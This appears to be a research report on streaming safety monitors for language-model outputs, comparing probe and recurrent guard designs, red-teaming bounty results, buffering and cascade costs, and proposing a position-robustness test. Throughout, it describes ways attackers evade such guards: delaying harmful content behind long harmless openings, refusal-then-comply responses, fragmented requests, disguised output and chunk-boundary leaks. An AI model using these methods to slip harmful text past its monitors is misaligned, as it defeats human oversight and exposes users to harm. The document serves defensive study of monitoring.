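Cunningham and colleagues built their linear probe for streamed responses, so they needed a score at every token, but they had only one label per exchange, harmful or harmless. They changed ordinary training in two ways to make this work.

The first is smoothing. In training, the probe's output at token *t* is the mean of its raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't make a harmless exchange look harmful. In use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window because it is simpler to run. The researchers did not try training with an EMA, so the probe's scores are smoothed slightly differently in use than in training.

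The other change is to the loss. If *z̄*ₜ is the smoothed score and *y* the label of the whole exchange, the loss is:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ · CE(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z̄*ⱼ / τ)

Here *p*ₜ is the smoothed score converted to a probability, CE is again the cross-entropy, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get.

If every token had equal weight, two roast guides with the same opening but different labels would train the probe to score that opening at 50%. Softmax weighting gives little weight to tokens the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both guides with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens get the most weight, so training heavily penalizes confident false alarms. This suits a latching monitor, which would stay triggered after a single false alarm.

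Cunningham and colleagues describe the weight on harmless-looking tokens as negligible, but their total weight depends on the length of the opening. If a harmless opening has 950 positions with a smoothed score of −2, and 50 harmful positions follow with a score of +2, each harmful position has 55 times the weight of a harmless one, yet the opening still gets 26% of the total weight. An opening ten times as long would get 78%. If the 950 positions scored −5 instead, they would get less than 2%. The loss therefore protects a long opening well only when the probe is already confident that the opening is harmless.

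In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The combined loss also beat training on the running maximum, the method from Anthropic's earlier classifiers, in which only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal. With activations from all the model's layers, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed at a threshold where 0.1% of ordinary chats were refused.

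These results are strong evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence about delayed harm. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even long before or after the harm began, and it cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues do not break the results down by where the harm began.

### Kelp's learned memory

An EMA forgets at a fixed rate. *Kelp*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, learns when to forget. It is a monitor with 20 million parameters that reads the activations of the protected model and updates a gated recurrent state at each token. It starts from a summary of the user's prompt, and then does the following for every token of the response:

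1. Compress the new activations into a shorter list of numbers.
2. Compute an update gate, which sets how much of the memory to replace, and a reset gate, which sets how much of the old memory to consult.
3. Form a candidate memory from the new input and the part of the old memory that the reset gate lets through.
4. Mix the candidate with the old memory in the proportion set by the update gate.
5. Push the result slightly further in the direction it just moved, to anticipate a rising risk, and convert it to a score.

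In use, the push in step 5 is only 1/2,048 of the last change, so the gates control nearly all of how the memory changes. If the update gate stayed at 0.01, only 37% of the original memory would remain after 100 harmless tokens and almost none after 1,000. At 0.001, 37% would remain after 1,000. But the candidate also depends on the old memory, so the network could learn to copy a piece of evidence forward for much longer. The equations allow both fast and slow forgetting, and the trained weights determine which happens.

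*Kelp* also has only one label per response. Its loss pushes the scores of the first ten tokens toward harmless and those of the last ten toward the response's label. For the tokens in between, one term penalizes every change in the score to limit fluctuations, and another is meant to keep the score from falling once it has risen.

The paper appears to print that last term with the wrong sign. If *q*ₜ is the score for harm, the printed term is the average of ReLU(*q*ₜ − *q*ₜ₋₁), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A rise from 0.3 to 0.8 would add a penalty of 0.5, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 would add none. The text says the term penalizes falls, which requires ReLU(*q*ₜ₋₁ − *q*ₜ). The printed version would be right if *q* were the score for "harmless", so the error may be in the notation and not in the code. Applying the printed formula to the harm score would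 train a monitor against raising that score, even when harmful content appears.

The requirement on the last ten tokens matters most for memory. When the sixteenth paragraph of the roast guide is the forbidden one, the final tokens are about cooking, but their target is still "harmful". The monitor therefore has to remember the evidence through fourteen harmless paragraphs, or about 1,900 tokens. Few training examples are likely to require this, because Li, Wu and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens and did not place the harm at chosen positions.

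The parts were tested separately on answers from Qwen3-8B to prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset. One F1 score uses the verdict at the last token, and the other counts a response as flagged if any token crosses the threshold, as a latching monitor would.

| Version | F1, last token | F1, any token |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on the current token | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| With gated memory | 0.84 | 0.51 |
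| With the temporal loss | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| With both | 0.85 | 0.83 |

With memory but without the temporal loss, the monitor was usually right by the end of a response, but its any-token score was far lower, most likely because it crossed the threshold at some point in too many harmless responses. Adding the loss fixed this. Using the loss without memory made the any-token score worse, so the gain comes from combining them. On another benchmark, S-Eval, the any-token score was 0.90 with memory alone and 0.92 with the full version, so the loss matters much more on some data than on others.

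The full monitor, set to stop at the first flagged token, reduced the share of harmful answers to the WildGuard prompts from 16.5% to 2.0%. Its macro F1 on the FineHarm test set was 97.6. The guard from Li, Sheng and colleagues scored about the same, 97.5, but was trained on word-level labels, which *Kelp* did not use.

### HaloGuard's two-part alarm

HaloGuard 2.0, by Lenin and colleagues, uses a rule with almost no memory. It stops a response if one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row each have at least 0.70. The high threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches text that drifts into harm without any one token standing out. In the toy example, a score of +2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, so the rule would stop the response at the second harmful token, however long the opening. It would never stop a response in which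 only one token in ten was harmful.

The developers chose such a short memory so that the guard could flag a harmful response of one to three tokens. A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't do that, but it can still do well on benchmarks, where very short harmful answers are rare. The developers' multilingual guard doesn't meet this requirement, since it needs three tokens in a row scoring 0.675 or more and so can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

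This reasoning counts against a strict 16-token window, but two facts weaken it. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average whatever tokens are available when an exchange is shorter than the window. Their monitor is also meant for detailed weapons instructions, which are rarely as short as three tokens. The best window length depends on the shortest harmful passage the operator needs to catch.

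HaloGuard's alarm rule has so little memory that it depends on the underlying model to connect distant parts of a response. Of the model's 24 layers, 18 compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, and the other 6 can attend to every earlier token directly. For the five scattered sentences to trigger an alarm, these layers have to combine them and produce a high score at the fifth.

### Does learned memory fade?

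No published study appears to have measured how long a learned recurrent monitor retains evidence of harm. A researcher could test this simply by following a mildly suspicious sentence with more and more harmless text, recording how the score changes, and then adding a second suspicious sentence to see whether the two still trigger an alarm together. Neither *Kelp* nor HaloGuard includes such a test.

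*Kelp*'s results on FineHarm hint indirectly at how much its monitor forgets. The monitor caught 99.06% of harmful responses when any token could trigger the alarm and 98.36% when only the last token counted. So in about nine of the test set's nearly 1,300 harmful responses, the score crossed the threshold and later fell back below it. That is very little forgetting, but the monitor rarely had to retain evidence for long, because harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly through the response and usually appear shortly before the last token.

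While training HaloGuard, Lenin and colleagues found by accident that earlier text leaves a trace in the model's fixed-size memory. Developers often pack several unrelated examples into one sequence to save computation. When the team tried this on a small two-layer version of the model, the activations for the same example changed depending on which example came before it, so they trained without packing. This doesn't show whether the trace still holds anything useful about harm after 1,000 tokens.

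Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to expose this kind of forgetting. A latching monitor stays triggered once its score crosses the threshold, so forgetting matters only for evidence too weak to cross the threshold alone. A benchmark with plainly harmful passages contains little such evidence.

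## What published attacks and red-teaming show

Attackers may find these weaknesses before they show up in benchmarks. The two most useful public accounts of attacks on streaming guards come from Astroware, which makes HaloGuard, and from Anthropic. Astroware reports that delaying harmful content worked but gives no success rates, and Anthropic doesn't break its success rates down by type of attack.

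### HaloGuard's two evasions

Lenin and colleagues write that an attacker could get past an earlier model by putting one refusal sentence before a harmful answer, or by placing harmful content after a long harmless stretch. This is the most direct public statement that delay can defeat a streaming guard. But they don't say how often either method worked, how long the harmless stretch had to be, or how often the same content got through without that stretch. The released guard already misses about a fifth of harmful benchmark responses, so without that last figure we can't tell how much the delay added.

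To counter the refusal sentence, the developers trained the guard on responses that refuse and then comply. To counter the long harmless stretch, they added the second scoring window at the end of the response. The second fix suggests that the earlier model scored only the start of a response and so never received the harmful content. If so, the clearest published case of a delay attack may show a gap in coverage rather than dilution or forgetting.

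The refusal sentence delays the harmful text by perhaps 15 tokens, too few to fill a window or dilute anything, so the guard must have read the harmful text and still scored it as safe. The training data may explain this. The first HaloGuard 2.0 corpus has 94,455 plain refusals, all harmless, and very few harmful responses that open harmlessly. If the earlier model learned from similar data, an opening refusal almost always meant a safe answer. The guard could then judge a response by its first sentence, much as the prompt shortcut lets it judge by the question.

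Neither fix comes with a before-and-after result. The closest figure is the 47.6% onset recall of an averaged guard like the released one, but that test doesn't separate opening refusals from long lead-ins.

Astroware also runs a continuing competition in seven-day cycles. Outsiders spend four days attacking a system protected by both a prompt guard and HaloGuard 2.0, and the developers spend the next three retraining. The developers assign each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. For attacks assigned to HaloGuard 2.0, they also mark where the harmful content begins and add a harmless answer to the same prompt. They track three classes of attack on the output: late onset, refusal followed by compliance, and changes of format such as an encoding or another language. Lenin and colleagues don't publish weekly success counts for each class, which would be the best available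 evidence on delay.

### Anthropic's bounty programs

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to look for a single method for getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. To count as a success, an answer had to score at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on an automated checklist of expected details.

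| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One guard that reads prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version of that guard | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system produced one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A rate based on one event is very uncertain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

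The campaigns also differed in ways that aren't reflected in these calculations. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their checklists, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The choice of questions can matter a lot. In the company's earlier program, which Sharma and colleagues describe, only four reports succeeded on the hardest of ten questions, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

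The results also depend on who attacks the system. No bounty participant found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, meaning methods that work on most questions in a subject. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no such finding for the production system, but doesn't say whether the same experts attacked it.

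### Fragments, disguises and long answers

We can learn little about delay from these rates, because Cunningham and colleagues don't describe the method behind each vulnerability, including the one in the production system. They do say that the oldest system was vulnerable to fragmented requests and disguised output.

In a fragmented request, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless prompt and has the model put them together. As in thin spreading, no piece looks harmful alone, so a guard has to combine them. But the pieces are in the prompt, and the model may gather them into one place when it answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond. The roast guide with five scattered sentences is harder to detect in this respect, because the answer never brings the sentences together. Disguised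 output can appear anywhere in a response. An attacker could combine fragmented requests or disguised output with delay, but neither requires it.

Attacks in the earlier program came closer to spreading harmful content thinly. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it and submitted 113 reports. The most serious reports mostly relied on rewording a question so that it seemed harmless or on getting very long answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the long answers mainly exploited the grading, because a long text full of technical detail earns points even if much of it is irrelevant.

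Another reading is that the guard failed to stop real harmful details that were spread through a lot of tangential text. The paper doesn't give the guard's scores on these answers, so we can't rule this out. But Sharma and colleagues think many of the answers were much less useful than their grades implied. If so, the guard may have been right to pass them.

Both programs tested whole systems, which makes it hard to judge the guard that reads the output. When Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against a safety-trained model with no guards. Adding a prompt guard cut this to 2%, and adding an output guard as well cut it to 0.5%. The prompt guard had already stopped most of the attacks, so few tested whether the output guard could catch harmful content late in a response.

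### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attack that gets past the guard is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised output cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

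Someone who needs correct technical instructions and can't check them gains little from a model that is close to guessing. But Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find other attacks that preserve more of the model's ability, because these two reduced it by such different amounts.

Delaying harmful content may reduce the quality of the answer less than disguising it, because the model writes the harmful paragraph in plain language and doesn't have to encode anything while it works out the answer. Quality could still drop, for example if the model handles the harmful part more briefly after a long answer about something else. No one appears to have measured this. If the drop is small, a delay attack would be more useful to an attacker than a disguise that gets past the guard equally often.

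### No public test isolates position

No public study appears to have tested the effect of delay directly. Such a test would place the same harmful passage at different points in a model's response, keep everything else the same, and measure whether and how soon a streaming guard flags it.

The position test by Chen and colleagues is the closest thing to one. For responses, the gap between average recall at the two ends and at the three positions between them was 0.1 points at 256 words and 17.9 points at 16,384 words. Guards did no better at the end of a long response than in the middle, so nearly all of the gap must come from the start. This implies that they caught a sample at the start about 36 points more often than the same sample placed later.

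This is a large effect, but it comes from assembled texts that most of the guards judged only when complete. Moving a harmful answer later probably also puts filler between it and the question it answers, so position may not be the only thing that changed.

A second near miss, from Ant Group, is SingStreamBench, a benchmark for streaming guards that Cui, Jiang and colleagues introduce in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). They built it partly because most harmful responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. For some items, they put harmless background or a disclaimer before a harmful answer. For others, they combined a harmful question with up to three harmless ones, so that harmless text came first. The benchmark has 210 manually checked items, and a larger version has 2,428.

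Comparing the lengthened answers with the originals would come close to a direct test of delay, but the main streaming results combine all item types. The table shows AUROC calculated over single tokens rather than whole answers. Cui and colleagues trained the last three guards with the same data and design, changing only the training method.

| Guard | FineHarm | SingStreamBench | Larger version |
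|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
| Probe trained with *Kelp*'s method | 0.951 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Probe trained with Anthropic's method | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

The four guards score almost the same on FineHarm but differ by up to nine points on SingStreamBench, so testing on an ordinary dataset can miss differences in how well guards locate harm. The harmless openings are a likely reason for the larger gap, but not the only possible one, because some items change the question instead and Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on different data.

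The same guards still separated harmful responses from harmless ones well, with response-level AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on both versions of SingStreamBench. This is limited evidence that a harmless opening does little to hinder detection, because the measure uses the highest score anywhere in the response. A high score on the harmless opening therefore counts as much as one on the harmful content. *NExT-Guard* reports that some streaming guards do tend to flag responses before the harm appears.

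*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) covers a parallel case in video, comparing harm that starts late in a generated video with harm present from the beginning. Late pornography was much harder for an image moderator, at 27.96 frames against 4.82, where fewer is better. For harm that consists of a sequence of actions, a model that analyzes video did better on late starts, at 0.47 frames against 0.86. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary opening gives the model something to contrast the harm with.

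Chen and colleagues found that guards caught fewer harmful samples when the filler was on an unrelated subject. This is slight evidence against the idea that a text guard might also benefit from contrast, as when a cooking guide suddenly turns to something else.

### Grading the evidence

| Failure | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | HaloGuard's disclosure, without rates; a position test on assembled texts | Indirect test |
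| One small passage in a long text | Padded samples given to 15 guards | Direct test for finished texts, indirect for streams |
| Harm scattered in pieces | Red-teaming with fragmented requests | Indirect test |
| Memory loss | The arithmetic of aggregation rules | Inference |

The grade for delay would rise to a direct test if Astroware published success rates along with the details of the attacks.

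The strongest evidence is about small harmful passages in long texts. Chen and colleagues padded samples with encyclopedia text, and also tested six guards on 960 prompts made with a published attack that hides a harmful request in long, harmless generated text. The guards caught 65% of these prompts on average, with a range of 35% to 93%. So dilution also happens with text that imitates a real attack, at least in prompts.

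The closest evidence on harmful content scattered through an answer comes from requests scattered through a prompt. No one has tested whether a streaming guard can connect harmless-looking sentences in an answer.

The evidence for memory loss is the weakest. The Gemini probes that averaged over very long prompts missed nearly every attack, but averaging dilutes old evidence rather than discarding it. The SingStreamBench results for *Kelp*'s method aren't evidence of memory loss either, because Cui and colleagues used only its training method and left out its gated memory.

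Red-teaming alone is also unlikely to fill this gap. An attack can succeed because the monitor lost earlier information or because it never detected the harm, and only the operator, who can see the monitor's scores, can tell which happened.

### Minor threat or missing measurement?

Anthropic's programs give some reason to think delay is a minor threat. In the earlier one, participants knew the system's architecture, could earn up to $15,000, and could ask for answers in any form. Delay is easy to think of and probably doesn't make the answer much worse. If it worked well, we would expect both papers to list it among the successful strategies, but neither does. An attacker also has to get a safety-trained model to write the harmful part, and putting it late doesn't obviously make that easier.

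Another result from Ant Group could support the same conclusion. Cui and colleagues took 500 questions, each with the harmless opening of an answer, recorded their probe's score at the opening's last token, and had the model continue each opening eight times. About 2% of the continuations turned harmful in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest. If a model's activations reveal harm before it appears in the text, a long opening gives the monitor more time to act. But 350 of the openings came from harmful items and 150 from harmless ones, and the model had read the questions, so the score may largely reflect which questions were harmful. In that case, it would not help when the question is innocent.

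Anthropic's papers don't mention delay, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it worked on more than five of eight questions, so one that worked on two would not appear in the rates. The prototype in the earlier program also refused far more ordinary traffic than most operators would accept. Both programs covered only weapons of mass destruction. A guard that also has to cover fraud, drugs and self-harm must handle far more legitimate text that resembles harmful text, so it can't be as strict.

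On balance, the evidence better supports the view that delay is under-measured than the view that it is minor. Most datasets contain few late onsets, no developer has published success rates for delay attacks, and the one guard with a published onset recall missed about half of the harmful turns. Delay may do little to weaken a large guard that reads the whole exchange and enforces one narrow policy, and nothing in Anthropic's results contradicts that. The concern is greater for small open guards trained on short responses, the only kind whose developers have said that delay worked.

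## How much text to hold back before showing it

If an application displays each token as soon as it is generated, users can see some harmful text before the guard detects it, even when the guard catches harm that appears late in a response. Lenin and colleagues list this leak among HaloGuard 2.0's limitations. They advise operators who can't accept it under their most severe policies to hold back a short buffer of text.

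### What a buffer can fix

Suppose the application always holds back the newest *b* tokens, and the guard raises its alarm on the *d*th harmful token. The leak is then:

leaked tokens = max(0, *d* − *b*)

The moving average in the earlier example needed 7 harmful tokens. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, three buffers would have these effects:

| Buffer | Harmful tokens the user sees | Added wait |
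|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 7 | None |
| 5 tokens | 2 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 tokens | 0 | 0.4 seconds |

The user waits only once, before the first word. After that, text appears at the usual speed, and the application releases the last few tokens as soon as the response ends and passes its final check. A 7-token buffer would be enough here, and the other 13 tokens cover responses on which the guard is slower. Wei and colleagues check each token before releasing it, which is effectively a one-token buffer and would still leak six of the seven tokens.

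An operator should size the buffer for the longest detection delay it wants to cover, rather than the average. This works only if the delay has a limit. When a monitor averages its scores over the whole response, an attacker can make the delay longer than any fixed buffer.

If the guard never raises an alarm, a buffer only delays the harmful text by 0.4 seconds. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* defines a measure that covers this case, called exposure, which is the number of harmful frames a viewer has seen when the guard acts. Exposure is zero if the guard acts by the onset of the harmful content, and it includes all the remaining harmful frames if the guard never acts. The equivalent exposure in text, for a forbidden paragraph that the guard misses, is about 130 tokens, whatever the size of the buffer.

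Misses also seem to be more common than late alarms. Kavumba and colleagues tested guards on the Qwen Team's 813 harmful responses and counted an alarm as late if it came after the end of the first harmful sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B was late on 2.2% of responses and missed 7.9%, while their own guard was late on 2.5% and missed 4.9%. A long enough buffer would fix the late alarms and any leak within the first harmful sentence, but not the misses. Misses probably outnumber late alarms by even more when the harm starts late in a response, since the averaged HaloGuard model missed just over half of the answers that turned harmful partway through.

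A short buffer also does little when harmful sentences are far apart. If the five sentences are evenly spaced through the roast guide, the fifth comes about 3,200 tokens after the first. If a guard detects the harm at the fifth sentence, the application can keep all five from the user only by holding back more than a minute of text. A short buffer would still withhold the fifth, which may be enough if the other four are useless without it.

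### Whole responses, chunks or sentences

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to hold back the whole response until the guard has checked it. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, this is the default in NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit for adding safety checks to applications. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 80 seconds for the roast guide. The guard sees the full context, but a single verdict on a text that long can miss harmful content diluted by the benign text around it. An operator who buffers the whole response would do better to also score it in pieces.

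NeMo Guardrails can also stream in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default of 200 new tokens per chunk, which the guard reads together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. By default, the user receives each chunk before the guard checks it. In the roast guide, the sixteenth paragraph starts at about token 2,000, where the eleventh chunk begins, so the user would get the whole forbidden paragraph and then an error message. NVIDIA warns that objectionable text may already have reached the user and leaves the application to handle it.

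Operators can change one setting so that the check runs before the text is shown. The first text then appears after 4 seconds, plus the time the check takes. NVIDIA's suggested "safety-first" configuration uses chunks of 300 tokens, which raises the 4 seconds to 6. Smaller chunks shorten the wait but give the guard less context.

Even when the application checks each chunk before showing it, a harmful passage can leak if it crosses a chunk boundary. Its first half may look harmless, pass the check and reach the user before the second half makes the meaning clear. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a fix in which the application releases a chunk only after checking it together with the next one. That system looks for planted marker strings, so its designers can make each chunk as long as the longest string, but harmful prose has no such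 maximum length.

SentGuard holds back text one sentence at a time. The model writes each sentence into a hidden buffer, and the guard reads the question and the response so far while the model writes the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after it passes. Across five benchmarks, *SentGuard* reports that the guard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point. Much of the early detection comes from adding partial responses to the training data, which raised the share caught within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest.

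These figures are based on counting sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so we can learn little about delayed harm from the 90.5%. Also, if the guard recognizes harm one sentence late, the first harmful sentence has already passed the check and reached the user.

Checking text while the model writes adds very little delay. *SentGuard* simulated this on responses averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, with a guard that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a response. Running the checks while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the next chunk did.

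The table compares these methods on the roast guide, again at 50 tokens per second and leaving out the guard's own running time.

| Method | Wait before first text | What the user has when the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | 80 seconds | Nothing |
| NeMo Guardrails, show first | Almost none | Everything, including the flagged chunk |
| NeMo Guardrails, check first | 4 seconds | All earlier chunks |
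| SentGuard, 10-token sentences | 0.2 seconds | All earlier sentences |
| 20-token buffer | 0.4 seconds | All but the latest 20 tokens |

### Had blocked answers already leaked harm?

Sharma and colleagues tested how much their 2025 guards leaked without a buffer. They took about 10,000 outputs from attempts to get chemical-weapons information, 96.7% of which the system blocked. When only the output guard had stopped an answer, they cut it off at the first token whose score crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared each truncated answer with an unguarded model's answer to the same question and judged 117 of them harmful.

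The published leak rate of 1.17% is 117 out of all 10,000 attempts. Many of those attempts couldn't leak anything because the prompt guard stopped them before the model answered. To judge how promptly the output guard acts, we need the number of answers that it alone stopped, which the paper doesn't give. The leak rate for those answers would be 2.3% if there were 5,000 of them, or 11.7% if there were 1,000.

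About 330 more attempts got past both guards. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but if all were harmful, misses would outnumber leaks by almost three to one.

The test also provides little evidence about late harm. The attacks sought answers to ten direct questions about chemical weapons, and the paper doesn't report where in the answers the harm began. The output guard was trained to predict the finished answer's label, so it could often have flagged an answer from its opening, which is much harder when the question is innocent. Sharma and colleagues also didn't report how many of the 117 leaks a buffer would have prevented, although they could easily have checked by cutting another 20 tokens from each truncated answer and judging it again.

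### The cost of checking a long answer

Holding text back is cheap, but checking it can be expensive. If a guard rereads the whole prefix at every check, its total work grows roughly with the square of the response's length. A guard that stores its internal state and carries it forward reads each token once. For the 4,000-token roast guide, leaving out the question and the guard's instructions, the totals are:

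| Method | Tokens the guard reads |
|---|---|
| Reread the prefix at every token | 8,002,000 |
| Reread the prefix every 10 tokens | 802,000 |
| Read 200-token chunks with 50 tokens of context | 4,950 |
| Carry stored state forward | 4,000 |

Reading the text in chunks takes almost as little compute as using stored state, but a guard that reads chunks loses all information from more than 50 tokens back, while stored state retains at least some of it.

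In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) compared the time taken with stored state and with rescanning for a much simpler monitor, which searches for fixed text patterns and can't judge meaning. On 16,384 characters, about the length of the roast guide, checking every 64 characters took 30.2 milliseconds with stored state and 96.6 milliseconds with rescanning. When the monitor checked every 512 characters, rescanning was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4. Stored state therefore saves the most time when checks are frequent. It also detects patterns that a fixed overlap between chunks would miss, such as two words on the same line with any amount of text between them.

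Language-model guards can also save computation by processing their instructions once and reusing the result, since the instructions are the same for every check. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that does this. Fixed instructions make up about 93% of its guard's input, and nine out of ten checks finish within about 61 milliseconds. The saving shrinks as the response grows. Prompts that exceed the system's length limit, 2.1% of the total, are rejected without being checked.

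HaloGuard 2.0 carries stored state forward, and Lenin and colleagues found that its time per token barely changed between 128 and 1,024 tokens into a response. But their figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token comes from dividing the time for one step among 64 responses. Each response still waits 23.7 milliseconds for its next verdict, so a guard that scores one token per step can keep up with only about 42 tokens per second per response.

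At 50 tokens per second, such a guard would fall further behind as the response got longer. When the model reached the sixteenth paragraph of the roast guide, the guard would be more than 300 tokens behind, and a 20-token buffer would be useless. Scoring several tokens in one step would solve this, and HaloGuard's design allows it. In any case, applications should release only text the guard has already scored. Otherwise, when the guard is slow, harmful text late in a response can reach the user before it is scored, even if the guard would have detected it.

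### When a cheap probe decides what the guard reads

The production system from Cunningham and colleagues is a cascade, which saves money by running a stronger guard only on what a cheap monitor finds suspicious. If the probe's score crosses a low threshold, the exchange goes to a guard built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

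Over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, every million exchanges led to about 55,000 checks by the guard (5.5%) and 500 flags for refusal (0.05%). The table compares how much compute the system and earlier designs use, with the oldest system, which has separate prompt and output guards, set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single guard that reads prompt and response | 150 | 0.038% |
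| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system therefore uses about 40 times less compute than the single-guard design, but not all of the saving comes from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer guard model and its optimizations cut compute by a factor of three on their own. A single guard with the same improvements would use about 50 units on this scale, about 14 times as much as the probe-first design. The cascade's saving makes it practical to run a much better guard on the exchanges that reach it.

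The stronger guard never reads an exchange if the probe's score stays below the threshold, so the system misses any attack the probe misses. Suppose the probe forwards 60% of roast guides that contain a forbidden paragraph, and the guard catches 95% of those. The system catches 57% overall, and even a perfect guard could raise that only to 60%. A buffer wouldn't help with the other 40%, because they wouldn't trigger an alarm.

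The probe's low threshold makes such misses less likely. It sends on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses, so a harmful paragraph only has to look mildly suspicious to be sent on. Red-teamers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which also suggests that the probe rarely misses a whole attack. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often the probe sends on an answer that turns harmful late.

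The probe's errors can also affect the second stage, where its score has slightly more weight than the guard's. If the final threshold were zero, a probe score of −3 would outweigh a guard score of +3, because the combined score would be −0.3. The actual thresholds aren't public, so we don't know whether an exchange with such a low probe score would reach the guard.

A cascade needs a longer buffer too, because the model keeps writing while the guard runs. If the probe reacts after 7 harmful tokens and the guard takes 300 milliseconds, the model has written 22 harmful tokens before the final alarm, and a 20-token buffer lets two of them reach the user. The application could instead pause the display whenever the probe calls the guard. At the production rate, about one exchange in 18 would have a brief pause.

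To measure how much late harm the probe misses, an operator could also send the guard a random sample of the long answers the probe passed. If the sample were 1% of all traffic, the guard would check about a fifth more exchanges.

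## What detection at any position requires

Buffers and cascades help only if the monitor detects harmful text wherever it appears. An operator can test for this but needs a clear standard for passing.

### A condition that can be tested

Take one harmful passage and place it in many responses that differ in three ways: the onset *o*, the total length *n*, and the spread *d*, which is the number of harmless tokens between one piece of the passage and the next. If the passage is in one block, *d* is 0. The operator chooses the limits α, β and *D*, and the monitor is position-robust within those limits if:

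miss rate(*o*, *n*, *d*) ≤ β for every *o*, *n* and *d*

detection delay(*o*, *n*, *d*) ≤ *D* for every *o*, *n* and *d*

false-alarm rate(*n*) ≤ α for every *n*

"Every" covers all responses up to the longest the application allows, and all spreads up to a maximum the operator states. The delay should be a high percentile, such as the 95th, because a few very late alarms may barely change an average.

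The condition needs fixed limits because a guard could perform equally well at every position and still miss half of all harmful passages. The limits apply to the worst combination because the attacker tries to choose it, which is also the reason for using Lorden's worst-case delay.

An alarm before the harmful text begins doesn't count as a detection, because another response with the same opening may stay harmless. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) distinguishes such alarms from detections on the Qwen Team's 813 harmful responses. At one setting, the team's smallest streaming guard flagged 84.7% of the responses, but its first alarm fell inside the marked harmful text in only 77.1%, and came too early or too late in the other flagged responses.

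When harmful sentences are scattered, the tester should measure the detection delay from the point where the text so far becomes harmful as a whole. The tester should also report how many of those sentences the user has received by then.

### Counting false alarms per response

If each harmless token has an independent chance *q* of triggering an alarm, the chance that the monitor wrongly stops a harmless response of *n* tokens is:

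1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 in 100,000, a monitor that stops a response at a single flagged token wrongly stops about 1% of 1,000-token responses and 9.5% of 10,000-token ones. The monitor is 99.999% accurate per token in both cases, but users notice when nearly one in ten long responses is cut off.

An average over all responses can hide this too. If nine out of ten responses have 500 tokens and the rest have 10,000, the same guard has an overall false-alarm rate of 1.4%, which looks acceptable. So the limit α has to hold at each length separately.

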